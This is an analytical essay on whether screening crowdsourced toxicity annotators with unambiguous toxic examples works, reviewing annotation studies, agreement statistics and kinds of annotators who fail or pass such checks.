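# Screening crowdsourced toxicity annotators with unambiguous examples

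## Toxicity labelling and the proposed check

Toxicity labelling means reading comments, posts or messages and recording how toxic each one is, so that a computer program can learn to make the same judgement. Researchers often do not know the people who do this work, called annotators, because a crowdsourcing platform finds them, pays them by the batch and passes on their answers. One way to screen annotators is to show each applicant a few examples that the research team agrees are plainly toxic, and to reject anyone who does not label them as toxic. This is meant to keep people with hateful views (hostile beliefs about a group of people) from influencing the labels and therefore the program.

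The check judges annotators by their answers to a handful of texts, so although it may be common sense, it relies on many assumptions.

### How a comment gets its label

The requester (the team that sets the task, chooses the annotators and uses the labels) begins by defining toxicity. The best-known definition comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that has run Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service, since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make somebody leave the conversation.

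Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people off, whereas Jigsaw's instructions to annotators require only one of the two. A rude reply that nobody would leave over is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. They also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people off. One experiment they cite found that people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

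Annotators then place each text on a scale. A common version has four points: very toxic, toxic, unsure and not toxic. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), three separate pools of annotators used this scale to rate the same 25,500 comments. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, fifteen in total.

Requesters turn those opinions into a single label in different ways. For Civil Comments, a collection of about two million comments from a news-site commenting system, three to ten annotators usually read each comment, and a label was applied if at least half of them chose it, according to *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020). *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) used another rule for 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, each with about ten ratings on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy. A comment counted as toxic if it had at least three toxic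 votes and more toxic votes than healthy ones, with neutral votes ignored. A comment with three toxic votes, two healthy and five neutral would therefore be labelled toxic. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) used an even broader rule, under which any rating above zero became a toxic label.

Other requesters keep the split in annotators' votes. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) showed each of 115,737 Wikipedia comments to at least ten annotators and asked whether it contained a personal attack, a category closely related to toxicity. They trained some classifiers (programs that sort texts into classes) on the majority answer and others on the share of annotators who saw an attack, so that seven votes in ten became 0.7. The classifiers trained on shares did better in every comparison, even at predicting the majority answer.

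Judgements of this kind influence how language models are trained and evaluated. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 29 used its scores to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and 61 used them to evaluate such models. The service will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but that will not undo the filtering already done.

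An annotator's influence on a label depends on how many others read the same text. If one of ten annotators marks a hateful comment as non-toxic, the share of toxic votes may fall from 0.7 to 0.6, which leaves the majority label unchanged. With only one annotator, that person's opinion is the label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) gave 3,800 of their 5,000 German TikTok comments to one annotator each and trained classifiers on exactly those comments. Labels bought in bulk from a language model, at about a tenth of the cost, trained better classifiers.

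Disagreement alone is poor evidence that something is wrong with an annotator, because annotators disagree so often. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Wulczyn and colleagues got 0.45. Hakimi and colleagues, whose annotators looked for hostility towards immigrants, got 0.49 in a pilot and 0.43 in the main round.

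### Entry checks and attention checks

An entry check is a test with known answers that an annotator must pass before the requester admits them to the task. Each example in it is a check item, and the pass mark is the number or share of items that the annotator must answer as the requester expects. Wulczyn and colleagues used an entry check of ten questions, drawn at random from a set balanced between attacks and harmless comments, with a pass mark of 70%. It removed roughly the worst 2% of contributors. The platform then inserted more test questions into the paid work, at a rate of 10%. Wulczyn and colleagues gave the purpose as data quality in general and made no claim about the beliefs of the people who failed.

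An attention check tests only whether the annotator is reading, typically by replacing a comment with an instruction to pick a particular answer. The result does not depend on the annotator's opinions.

Two of the eight annotators whom Hakimi and colleagues recruited illustrate the difference. All eight began with a qualification round of 50 comments. The team dropped Annotator 7, who got two of three attention checks right, which was below the 80% threshold. They also dropped Annotator 6, who passed the attention checks but hardly agreed with the other annotators about whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively. Annotator 6's average kappa, another agreement measure on which 0 means chance, was 0.13 for that question.

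Annotator 6 is the more instructive case because this person was apparently reading the text but judged it differently. The kappa of 0.13 is equally consistent with hostility to immigrants and confusion about the instructions. The team had not screened annotators for political orientation, which it lists as a limitation. The proposed check uses plainly toxic examples to try to detect hostility specifically.

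### The proposal in CrowdWorkSheets

Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, give dataset makers a list of questions to answer in writing, so that later users can see who labelled the data and under what conditions. They object that requesters treat annotators as interchangeable, even though people's experiences affect what they see in a text. On the selection of annotators, they ask whether certain perspectives should be privileged, and also: "Are there certain perspectives that would be harmful to include?" A requester who answers yes should explain how it screened those perspectives out.

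They then fill in the answers for an imaginary project. A team collected 20,000 English-language tweets and wanted annotators to label each on the four-point toxicity scale, to create a public benchmark for content moderation research. It did not want annotators who, for example, take part in hateful online communities, so it picked several tweets that its members "agreed were unambiguously toxic" and screened out every annotator who did not label them as toxic. The description omits the number of tweets used for screening, examples of them, and whether "unsure" counts as a fail.

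Díaz and colleagues describe the case study in *CrowdWorkSheets* as hypothetical, set it on a platform named HypotheticalPlatform, and say that they do not intend its answers as prescriptions. Its figures are also invented, including the 12% of the data that the team discards for poor quality and the low agreement score of 0.25, so nobody should cite them as results. Comparable tests exist. For example, OpenAI has used agreement with its own researchers on sensitive text as one criterion for choosing annotators. But the check in *CrowdWorkSheets* is an untested suggestion.

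Other choices in the same imaginary project fit poorly with the check. The team seeks out people with direct experience of online harassment, defined broadly to include forum moderators and people who have seen content disparaging a group they belong to. It also tells annotators to expect a variety of interpretations and asks for their personal best judgement. The task is therefore descriptive, meaning that it collects annotators' own opinions, rather than prescriptive, meaning that annotators apply a written rule.

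Asking annotators for their own opinions after removing those whose opinions were wrong is a little odd. The two steps are compatible only if there are some texts on which reasonable people would agree, and the whole proposal depends on that assumption.

The team also checks annotators as they work. Every batch of 40 tweets contains one attention check, two repeated tweets to test whether the annotator is consistent, and two tweets that the team has labelled in advance as inoffensive or highly offensive. If two or more of these five go wrong, the team throws out the batch. One disagreement with the team about an obvious case is therefore not enough by itself to get a batch thrown out, whereas the entry check, as described, allows no misses. Díaz and colleagues do not explain the difference.

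Finally, the team publishes every individual response, with some demographic information, and leaves later users to combine them. A later user could discount an annotator whose labels looked hostile, but could not reconsider an annotator whom the check had excluded.

### How often requesters screen a crowd

It is hard to say how many real projects use a check like this. The nearest evidence is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of published research on natural language processing (NLP). The audit used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The last row below divides its counts of screened crowds by its counts of crowdsourced tasks.

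| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation tasks | 766 | 1,901 |
| Crowdsourced tasks | 358 (46.7%) | 476 (25.0%) |
| Tasks reporting that they screened a crowd | 186 | 341 |
| The same, as a share of all tasks | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| The same, as a share of crowdsourced tasks | about 52% | about 72% |

The share of tasks that used crowds fell from nearly half to a quarter. Among crowdsourced tasks, reported screening became considerably more common. As a share of all tasks it fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, but that count includes tasks that had no crowd to screen. Some tasks used mixed pools, which may also contain crowd annotators. Adding all of these to the denominator still gives a rise, though a smaller one, from 51% to 64%.

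The audit's 72% covers screening by any qualification test or platform record, such as a 95% approval rate on earlier jobs, so it is not the share of requesters who test annotators' views. Very little of this screening may have anything to do with hateful views. The counts also depend on what papers report, so some of the rise may reflect better reporting rather than more screening. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words related to annotation, so the sample is not random. On the screening question, the language model matched the human readers' agreed answer for 87.5% of 64 test tasks.

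Much of the annotation work has moved to students, experts, colleagues and hired assistants, whose combined share of tasks grew from 32.2% to 53.1%. Papers on subjective and social language, including toxicity, still use crowds more than the rest of the field does, but it is easy to find ones that use these other groups instead. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in several languages, were seventeen university staff, doctoral candidates and students, eleven of whom reported never having been the target of toxic language. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used sixteen university-affiliated annotators, all men with some training in machine learning, and gave annotation quality as the reason for recruiting them.

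A requester who picks colleagues has also decided whose judgement counts, but without a test that an outsider could inspect. Small hand-picked teams also do not scale easily. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) needed three independent annotations for each of 540,000 tweets and got them from trained native speakers. Requesters who want that many judgements but cannot train everyone will still find a quick way of sorting applicants attractive.

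### The argument for the check

Díaz and colleagues describe the check in two sentences and do not argue for it at any length. Filled out, the case needs five premises:

1. There are examples that every acceptable annotator would call toxic.
2. People whose hateful views would distort the labels tend not to call those examples toxic.
3. Few other people fail to call them toxic.
4. Removing those who fail improves the labels.
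5. Doing so is fair, and worth the annotators lost.

There is some evidence that suitable examples exist. Hakimi and colleagues asked an outside expert to relabel 120 of their comments without seeing the earlier answers. The expert agreed with the annotators on 96.3% of the comments they had labelled unanimously, against 71.8% of those where they had split, but still disagreed on three of the 81 unanimous comments. If an "acceptable" annotator is defined as one who agrees with the team about these examples, the premise is true by definition and cannot support the check. The premise needs a standard for good labelling that does not depend on agreement with the team about these examples.

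Premises 2 and 3 both concern who fails, and one can hold without the other. An annotator who despises a group may still know that a slur against it is rude, and so pass a check meant to exclude them. Another may fail because they rushed or misread the scale, without bearing anyone ill will. Turning away a person whose labels would have been acceptable is a wrongful exclusion, and most of a check's exclusions could be wrongful even though the check appears to the requester to be working well.

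A check that correctly identifies unreliable annotators does not necessarily improve the labels. Removing these annotators may change almost nothing if they are rare and ten annotators vote on every text, but it could change a good deal if each text has only one annotator.

A requester might accept that the check improves the labels but still hesitate to use it out of concern for fairness. The people it turns away lose paid work over a handful of answers, and the remaining annotators may be fewer or less varied than the applicants.

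## What makes an example unambiguous

The first premise is that some examples are so clear that every acceptable annotator would call them toxic. An example is unambiguous if people agree on its label, but it matters which people. The hypothetical team that Díaz and colleagues describe relied on agreement among its own members. A stricter requester could require agreement among a varied group of annotators. A requester could also set agreement aside and write a rule that determines the label, regardless of how anyone feels about the text.

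These three standards can give different answers about the same comment. One comment in the data for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes homosexuality and "transgender sex" as deviations from normal human behaviour. All five LGBTQ annotators who read it called it toxic, but none of the five in a comparison pool, who were neither LGBTQ nor African American, did. A research team could agree unanimously that the comment is harmless or that it is toxic, depending on which pool the team resembled, and a varied group would split. A written rule might still settle the matter, since the comment seems to fit the project's definition of an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity.

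A rule can also settle a case in a way that few people would accept. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of why toxicity annotators disagree, mentions the comment "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." Under a rule that any offensive word makes a text offensive, this apology is offensive, though hardly anyone would leave a discussion over it.

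Agreement within a research team is the easiest of the three to establish, but it depends heavily on the size of the team. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, relabelled random posts from three existing datasets themselves. On 100 posts from one dataset, two members of the team agreed 81% of the time. When three more joined, all five agreed on only 56%, so about three in ten of the posts the first two had agreed on no longer had full agreement. A team that hand-picks plain examples would do better than this, but a report that everyone agreed still means little unless it gives the number of people.

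The same researchers also changed some of their labels when they changed the rule. Under their strict rule, one offensive word was enough to label a text toxic, while under their relaxed rule they judged whether the text as a whole could count as toxic. The two rules gave the same label for 95% of the posts from one dataset, 87% from another and 59% from the last.

### Opinions and rules

The terms descriptive and prescriptive come from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs a descriptive task, which works like a very detailed opinion survey, while a platform that wants to enforce its content policy needs a prescriptive one. Röttger and colleagues think both are legitimate but that requesters should choose one openly, because data collected without that choice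 neither records opinions properly nor reflects one consistently applied standard.

The idea of a right answer applies much more easily to prescriptive tasks than to descriptive ones. When annotators disagree in a prescriptive task, either somebody has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the requester can find out which. In a descriptive task, an unusual answer may be a mistake or a sincere opinion, and the requester cannot tell from the answer alone. Röttger and colleagues therefore hold that agreement scores cannot measure how well annotators perform when the task asks for their opinions.

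They ran an experiment to see how much the instructions matter. Sixty British annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. Each annotator received one of three sets of instructions at random, with twenty people in each group.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
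| Apply a two-part definition (abusive, and aimed at a protected group) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, and 0 again means chance-level agreement. Annotators who gave their opinions agreed 73.9% of the time, but their kappa was 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

The short definition did not raise agreement. Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment is about as short, so annotators who receive only Jigsaw's definition are probably giving their own opinions, even if the requester thinks they are applying a rule.

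Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so the experiment understates how much annotators ordinarily agree. This makes the effect of the detailed guidelines more impressive. The experiment shows that twenty strangers could apply the guidelines in much the same way, but not that the guidelines were right about what is hateful.

The check in *CrowdWorkSheets* precedes a descriptive task, which asks annotators for their own opinions. The expected answer to an item in the check is therefore only a prediction that nearly everyone will give that answer. Some of these predictions are safe. Röttger and colleagues cite a comparison of eight countries in which people everywhere judged support for mass murder or human trafficking to be very harmful, while their views on sexually explicit language varied a lot. A requester may reasonably want to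 know why an annotator departs from a near-universal opinion, but that annotator has still done what was asked by giving an opinion.

A requester could avoid the difficulty by making only the entry check prescriptive. The requester would give applicants a rule, test whether they can apply it, and then ask for their opinions in the paid task. The check would test comprehension fairly, but it would be a poor test of attitudes because people can apply a rule without agreeing with it.

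### Eleven pairs and fifty questions

*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev and colleagues, 2022) documents an unusually careful way of choosing check items. Its annotators read two versions of a comment that differed in the group mentioned and, rather than rating toxicity directly, said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one and keep the other. It usually would be, but not when a complaint that a film is "so old" is changed to "so gay", because the change turns an ordinary remark into an insult.

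Early pilots had attracted many bots, malicious annotators and people who had misunderstood the task, so the team added an entry check. It chose the items as follows:

1. The team wrote 11 pairs by hand, each meant to have a fairly obvious answer.
2. In a separate experiment, it showed the pairs to annotators and asked them to explain every answer in words.
3. It kept a pair only if at least eight of ten annotators gave the intended answer.
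4. It dropped a pair, whatever the vote, if anyone made a convincing argument against the intended answer.

The explanations are the best part of this procedure because they often reveal whether a dissenter was careless or noticed something the team missed, which a vote cannot do. One well-informed person can therefore persuade the researchers to reject an item that nine others accept. The researchers still decide which arguments are convincing, so this protection depends on their willingness to change their minds.

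The eight-in-ten rule is less strict than it looks. Suppose that annotators answer independently and that a fixed share of all suitable annotators would give the intended answer to a pair. The chance that the pair survives the vote is then:

| Share of all suitable annotators who would give the intended answer | Chance of at least eight in ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 38% |
| 80% | 68% |
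| 90% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% |

A pair that three in ten suitable annotators would answer "wrongly" passes as unambiguous more than a third of the time. That is tolerable in this entry check, which required nine correct answers out of ten, but it would be a serious flaw in a check that allowed no misses.

In part of their project, Dorner and colleagues turned a question of opinion into a question of fact by asking what the average American would consider unfair. The answer is still hard to verify. Where they also asked for annotators' own opinions, the totals were similar. For pairs made by swapping words, 84.9% of answers about the average American called different treatment unfair, compared with 85.9% of answers about the annotator's own view.

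However, the average American is not necessarily the person a comment is aimed at. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were neither direct stakeholders nor experts in hate speech, and they advise against using the labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes moderation.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a Google study, examined disagreement among African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and annotators who were neither. All of them had to understand the task, but a screening test that treated one group's reading of a contested comment as correct would have biased the comparison.

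The team therefore wrote 50 screener questions on toxicity and its subtypes, including identity attacks, and left out ambiguous examples that concerned the identity groups under study. Applicants who got a question wrong saw an explanation of the expected answer. Applicants needed a score of at least 75% to be considered, and the recruiting company then chose the highest scorers.

All three pools had done well on the same questions, but they still differed on the comments that followed. On the four-point scale, the African American pool's average rating differed from the comparison pool's by at least one point for 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so for 12.5%. Some of these gaps are bound to be due to chance, since each average rests on only five ratings. But chance would not explain why 71% of the comments with such large gaps mentioned one of the identities, compared with about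 49% of the comments with no gap.

The gaps went in both directions, so the overall rates were close. The comparison pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a small but statistically significant difference. They were 0.986 times those of the African American pool, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agreement on clear cases evidently does not carry over to unclear ones, and pools with similar overall rates can still disagree about whether particular comments are toxic.

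### How often people agree

Neither project shows how many comments are clear enough to serve as check items. Two other datasets give a rough idea.

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 participants in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same rating for only 15% of the comments.

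Nearly all of these were harmless. Just over half of the comments (53%) had a median rating of "not at all toxic", and the five participants were unanimous on 28% of those. That is about 15% of the dataset, so almost no comments can have received the same toxic rating from all five.

Requiring five identical answers on a five-point scale is strict, and a check that accepted any degree of toxicity would find more agreement. Kumar and colleagues also sampled contentious comments on purpose. In a pilot, they had sorted comments by Perspective API score, which runs from 0 to 1, and measured how often participants agreed. Agreement was 90% for scores below 0.1, about 65% for scores between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% for scores above 0.9. They drew half of the final dataset from the range between 0.5 and 0.8 and avoided most of the worst material. The 15% is therefore too low an estimate for online comments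 in general. The pilot also suggests that a high classifier score does not make a comment a safe check item, since agreement was only 80% in the top band.

In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) asked a simpler question, whether a text in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, was safe or unsafe. Ninety-five annotators who understood Singlish received detailed instructions and examples, and three of them labelled each of the 11,997 texts. All three agreed on 52.9% of the texts, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

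Agreement was higher within single categories: 67.3% for toxic, 70.6% for hateful and 95.5% for self-harm. Part of the difference is probably because a text could count as unsafe in seven ways, which gave annotators seven chances to disagree. The self-harm figure is also misleadingly high. Language models found only 82 texts encouraging self-harm in the full collection of 138,000, so the annotators were mostly agreeing that such encouragement was absent.

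In the pilot by Kumar and colleagues, people agreed most about comments with low toxicity scores. But Foo and Khoo found that their annotators tended to call too many texts unsafe, which reduced agreement on generally safe texts, so a requester cannot assume that harmless items need less testing.

None of this refutes the first premise, because a check needs perhaps ten items and even 15% of the dataset by Kumar and colleagues is about 16,000 comments. But comments that everyone calls toxic are scarcer than those everyone calls harmless, and they are likely to be cruder than most comments in the paid task.

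### Hard cases

Some kinds of text seem unambiguous to a research team but are not. A slur, for example, can be an insult from a stranger or a joke between friends, and annotators rarely know who wrote the comment. Arhin and colleagues quote a post containing the n-word as easy to classify as offensive. Its writer is complaining about a partner who always says "come over" and never takes them out. The post is offensive under the strict rule, which is based only on the words. But the word may well be reclaimed here, that is, used without malice among members of the group it insults. Using the post as a check item could therefore exclude the annotators who know this usage best.

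Arhin and colleagues asked whether each text would still be toxic if its author belonged to the group it mentioned. The answers matched their relaxed labels for 96% to 100% of posts. Either reclaimed language is rare in random samples, or it is hard to recognise from the text alone.

Dialect raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Classifiers make similar mistakes. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* cites a study in which Perspective API was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. If the members of a research team don't speak the dialect a text is written in, their unanimous agreement about it is weak evidence that the text is unambiguous.

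People disagree about whether swearing is toxic when it has no target. One of the datasets that Arhin and colleagues examined contains a post about shouting swear words at the television, which is labeled "offensive" although it insults no one. Some annotators use swear words as a shortcut to work faster, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but others sincerely regard swearing as toxic in itself. The guidelines that Arhin and colleagues wrote for themselves even list "lmao" among the abbreviations that can make a text offensive.

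Zhang and colleagues describe a similar split over quoted hate. Some annotators think a comment containing hateful words is toxic whatever its purpose, and others think quoting a bigot to criticise him is the opposite of toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes a commenter who called "he did this because he is gay" bigotry. Four of the five comparison annotators called the objection toxic, but none of the LGBTQ annotators did.

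Sarcastic comments split annotators in the same way. One commenter recalled Jesus telling people to love their neighbours unless the neighbour is gay, and again four out of five annotators in one group found the comment toxic while none in the other did. Another commenter remarked that a suspect was "not brown enough" for people to call him a terrorist. All five comparison annotators found this toxic and no African American annotator did. The team chose these comments from the 100 with the largest gaps in a set of 25,500, so a few such splits may be due to chance. The comments are more useful for illustrating how people come to disagree than for estimating how often they do.

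Coded phrases have the reverse problem, since only insiders understand them. In Singapore, "ceca" is a slur for Indian nationals, from the initials of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. "Sinkie" is a mocking word that Singaporeans use for themselves. Foo and Khoo quote a forum comment that contains both. An annotator from elsewhere could easily mark the slur as harmless without any ill will, or mistake the self-mockery for an insult.

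It is safest to keep all of these out of an entry check unless the applicants have a written rule that covers the case. But hateful views presumably distort labels most on texts that are open to argument, and a check made up of crude insults reveals little about how someone will label a veiled one. The Google team could accept that limitation because it wanted its annotators to differ on contested comments. A requester who wants to detect hostility among applicants, however, gives up the more informative items to be fair to people who read them differently.

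### Putting a set together

The imaginary team in *CrowdWorkSheets* used only toxic tweets, so an annotator who called everything toxic would pass. This could realistically happen, since the annotators in Singapore readily called texts unsafe. Half of the items should be harmless, as in the balanced test that Wulczyn and colleagues used, and some of the harmless ones should mention the groups that the toxic ones attack. Otherwise the check cannot catch people who flag any mention of those groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, four of the five comparison annotators gave a toxic label to a comment expressing fear for the gay members of the commenter's family. That comment is too contested to use as a test item, so a blander one would be needed.

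The toxic items should cover several target groups. An annotator may despise one group and be fair to the rest, so a set made up only of racist insults would miss annotators who despise women or a religion. Variety also keeps the check from becoming a test of political views. People are less inclined to call a comment toxic when they agree with it, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with insults to sports teams, a case where nobody would suspect a hateful ideology. If every item attacks a group that one political side defends, annotators from the other side will fail more often, partly because of ordinary partisanship.

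Members of the targeted groups should take part in the pilot, and the requester should count their answers separately, because a general sample can miss their disagreement. The Google team used a figure of 4.5% for the LGBTQ share of the US population. At that rate, ten people drawn at random would include no LGBTQ people about 63% of the time. Even in a large sample, 95% of people could agree on an answer while every LGBTQ member disagreed.

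Ten people from each group would still be too few. If a quarter of a group disagreed with the intended answer, ten members picked at random would all give that answer about one time in twenty. Thirty unanimous answers rule out dissent above roughly 10% with about 95% confidence, and sixty rule out dissent above 5%. Dorner and colleagues paid $1.83, apparently per person, for eleven answers with explanations. At that rate, thirty people from each of three groups would cost about $165 before platform fees. Such a pilot can show that almost everyone in certain named groups calls these examples toxic, which is weaker than the first premise but may be enough.

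Each item should also come with the rule that makes its answer right. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators on most projects do not record which guideline they applied to which text. The paper found one exception, a project on antisemitism whose annotators had to name the guideline that applied. A requester can easily record the rules in advance for a set of ten items. If no rule covers an item, its answer probably rests on the team's intuition alone. If a rule does cover it, an applicant who fails can see why, as applicants could in the Google team's screener, and can object if the rule seems wrong.

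Finally, the set needs regular review, because words become more or less offensive and annotators' views change over time. Before "ceca" became a slur, for example, a comment about trade policy containing the word would have worked as a harmless item. Dorner and colleagues recommend reassessing labels periodically because of such changes.

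## Which annotators fail the check and which pass

The second premise is that people whose hateful views would distort the labels tend not to call plainly toxic examples toxic. The third is that few other people mislabel these examples. Both are hard to establish because the requester sees only the answers, and people with very different beliefs can give the same answer.

### Reasons for an unexpected answer

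An applicant who sees a tweet calling an ethnic group vermin might mark it "not toxic" for several reasons. They may hold hateful views and see nothing rude in the tweet because they think it is true. They may be acting in bad faith, giving labels they know are wrong under the task's instructions. They may carelessly click before reading the tweet. They may misunderstand the language, the scale or the definition of toxicity. Or they may understand both the tweet and the instructions and honestly disagree that the tweet is toxic.

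These explanations can overlap. Hateful views are beliefs about people, whereas acting in bad faith means giving a label one thinks is wrong. An annotator who flips labels for fun is acting in bad faith but may not hate anyone. A bigot who sincerely finds the vermin tweet unobjectionable is disagreeing honestly, at least in a descriptive task.

The check in *CrowdWorkSheets* comes before a descriptive task, which asks annotators for their own opinions. A bigoted annotator who follows those instructions and answers sincerely fails the check, but could pass by ignoring them and giving the expected answer.

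Balayn and Bozzon (2019), in *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, use a simpler classification. They studied toxicity ratings of about 100,000 Wikipedia comments by some 3,500 annotators, who had already taken a ten-question test. They found three kinds of annotator whose labels differed from the majority's: spammers, people who made occasional mistakes, and people who interpreted comments differently. They would remove the first two groups and keep the third.

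Balayn and Bozzon tried CrowdTruth, which scores annotators by their agreement with others while making allowances for ambiguous texts. It identified spammers well when the only labels were "toxic" and "not toxic", but it could not distinguish occasional mistakes from valid minority opinions. They considered this tolerable because it affected only 2.33% of annotators.

CrowdTruth had nearly 300 labels per annotator on average, while a requester running an entry check has perhaps ten, although for much clearer texts.

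Honest disagreement was also common in this data. After the spammers were removed, only 10.5% of annotators always agreed with the majority, and about half disagreed with it roughly 15% of the time. One commenter wrote that somebody had "told me to stick my head in a bucket of lava". Six annotators rated the comment toxic, three neutral and one healthy. Balayn and Bozzon attribute this disagreement to personal perception.

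### Seven kinds of annotator

The table below assumes a check with only plainly toxic items, as in *CrowdWorkSheets*. The entries are predictions from the reasoning in this section, not measured results.

| Annotator | Likely result on the check | Likely effect on the real labels |
|---|---|---|
| Has hateful views and is candid about them | Fails, if the items cover the group they despise | Too few toxic labels on attacks against that group |
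| Has hateful views and hides them | Passes | The same, mainly on veiled or arguable attacks |
| Has hateful views but applies a written rule correctly | Passes | Little or none |
| Mislabels on purpose | Passes, if they want to be admitted | Possibly severe |
| Always gives the same answer | Passes with "toxic", fails with "not toxic" | Many wrong labels either way |
| Thinks offensive speech should not be flagged | Passes if they judge rudeness, may fail if they treat the label as a vote for removal | None in the first case, too few toxic labels in the second |
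| Misreads the language or the instructions | Often fails | Errors of many kinds, some of them easy to correct |

The check excludes bigots who answer candidly, as intended. It also excludes many people who misread the task, which may improve the labels but has nothing to do with hate. The other rows are more complicated.

Bigots who hide their views are the most obvious problem for the second premise, because they can answer the check items as expected and then give their real opinions on the comments that follow. Other annotators will usually outvote them on crude insults, so their labels matter most on comments where the vote is close.

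The premise concerns only people whose views would distort the labels, so someone with hateful views who applies a written rule correctly is not really a counterexample. Such people may be fairly common in prescriptive tasks. For *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets in several languages, three trained annotators per language or country followed extensive guidelines, and all three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. The tweets were a random sample, so most were probably harmless and easy to agree on. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues, which used only contested tweets, is better evidence that detailed guidelines can override differences of opinion. But neither project tested whether prejudiced annotators followed the rules.

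#### People who set out to deceive

People who mislabel on purpose must pass the check before they can do any damage, so they have a strong reason to answer it correctly. The nearest evidence about them comes from surveys. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 people on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower to answer 34 questions, mostly about themselves and their previous jobs. Of these people, 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks in the survey.

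Of the 568 who passed, only 335 gave perfect answers to the rest of the survey. Five experts read the responses of the other 233 and of everyone who had failed. They classed over 20% of the 233, or about 8% of all who passed, as "smart deceivers", who followed the required format but gave worthless answers, such as "one, two, three" as keywords describing a job.

Nearly 60% of those who failed the check were "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same text into several boxes. But the experts also found people who had followed the instructions and given valid answers, yet got a check question wrong, probably through inattention. Gadiraju and colleagues call them "gold standard preys" and put them at just over 6% of workers. They made up about 9% of those who failed if the 6% refers to the 665 people whom the experts classified, or about 14% if it refers to all 1,000. They also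 spent longer on the survey than the others who failed, which is not typical of people trying to cheat.

These rates will not carry over to toxicity labelling, because the checks tested attention and the deceivers mostly wanted easy money. But they show that a check can exclude conscientious people while admitting dishonest ones. Gadiraju and colleagues also caution that they inferred "maliciousness" from responses, which alone cannot reveal a person's real intentions. The same applies at least as strongly to a requester who infers hatred from a few labels.

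#### People who always give the same answer

Spammers are a better target for the check than bigots in one respect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets that kept the answers of people identified as spammers. One contained judgements of harmful language from 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk annotators, 40 of them spammers.

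Most of the spammers answered in patterns much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time rather than answer at random. The usual methods for detecting spammers often miss them, because anyone who always picks the most common answer will agree with the other annotators fairly often.

In toxicity labelling, the most common answer is usually "not toxic". A spammer who always chooses it may score well on measures of agreement but will immediately fail a check made up of toxic items. The check also needs harmless items to catch spammers who always answer "toxic". Fleisig and colleagues suggest using unambiguous test questions alongside statistical methods.

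#### People who object to flagging

Some people recognise hateful speech but do not want it removed. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 people in Germany and the United States rated how hateful invented social media posts were and chose what, if anything, should happen to each one. They found over 60% of the posts at least somewhat hateful, but the Americans wanted no action from the platform on 47% of posts and the Germans on 37%. Around 60% of participants thought that "Women should be punched in the face" was very or extremely hateful, but no more than 52% wanted it deleted.

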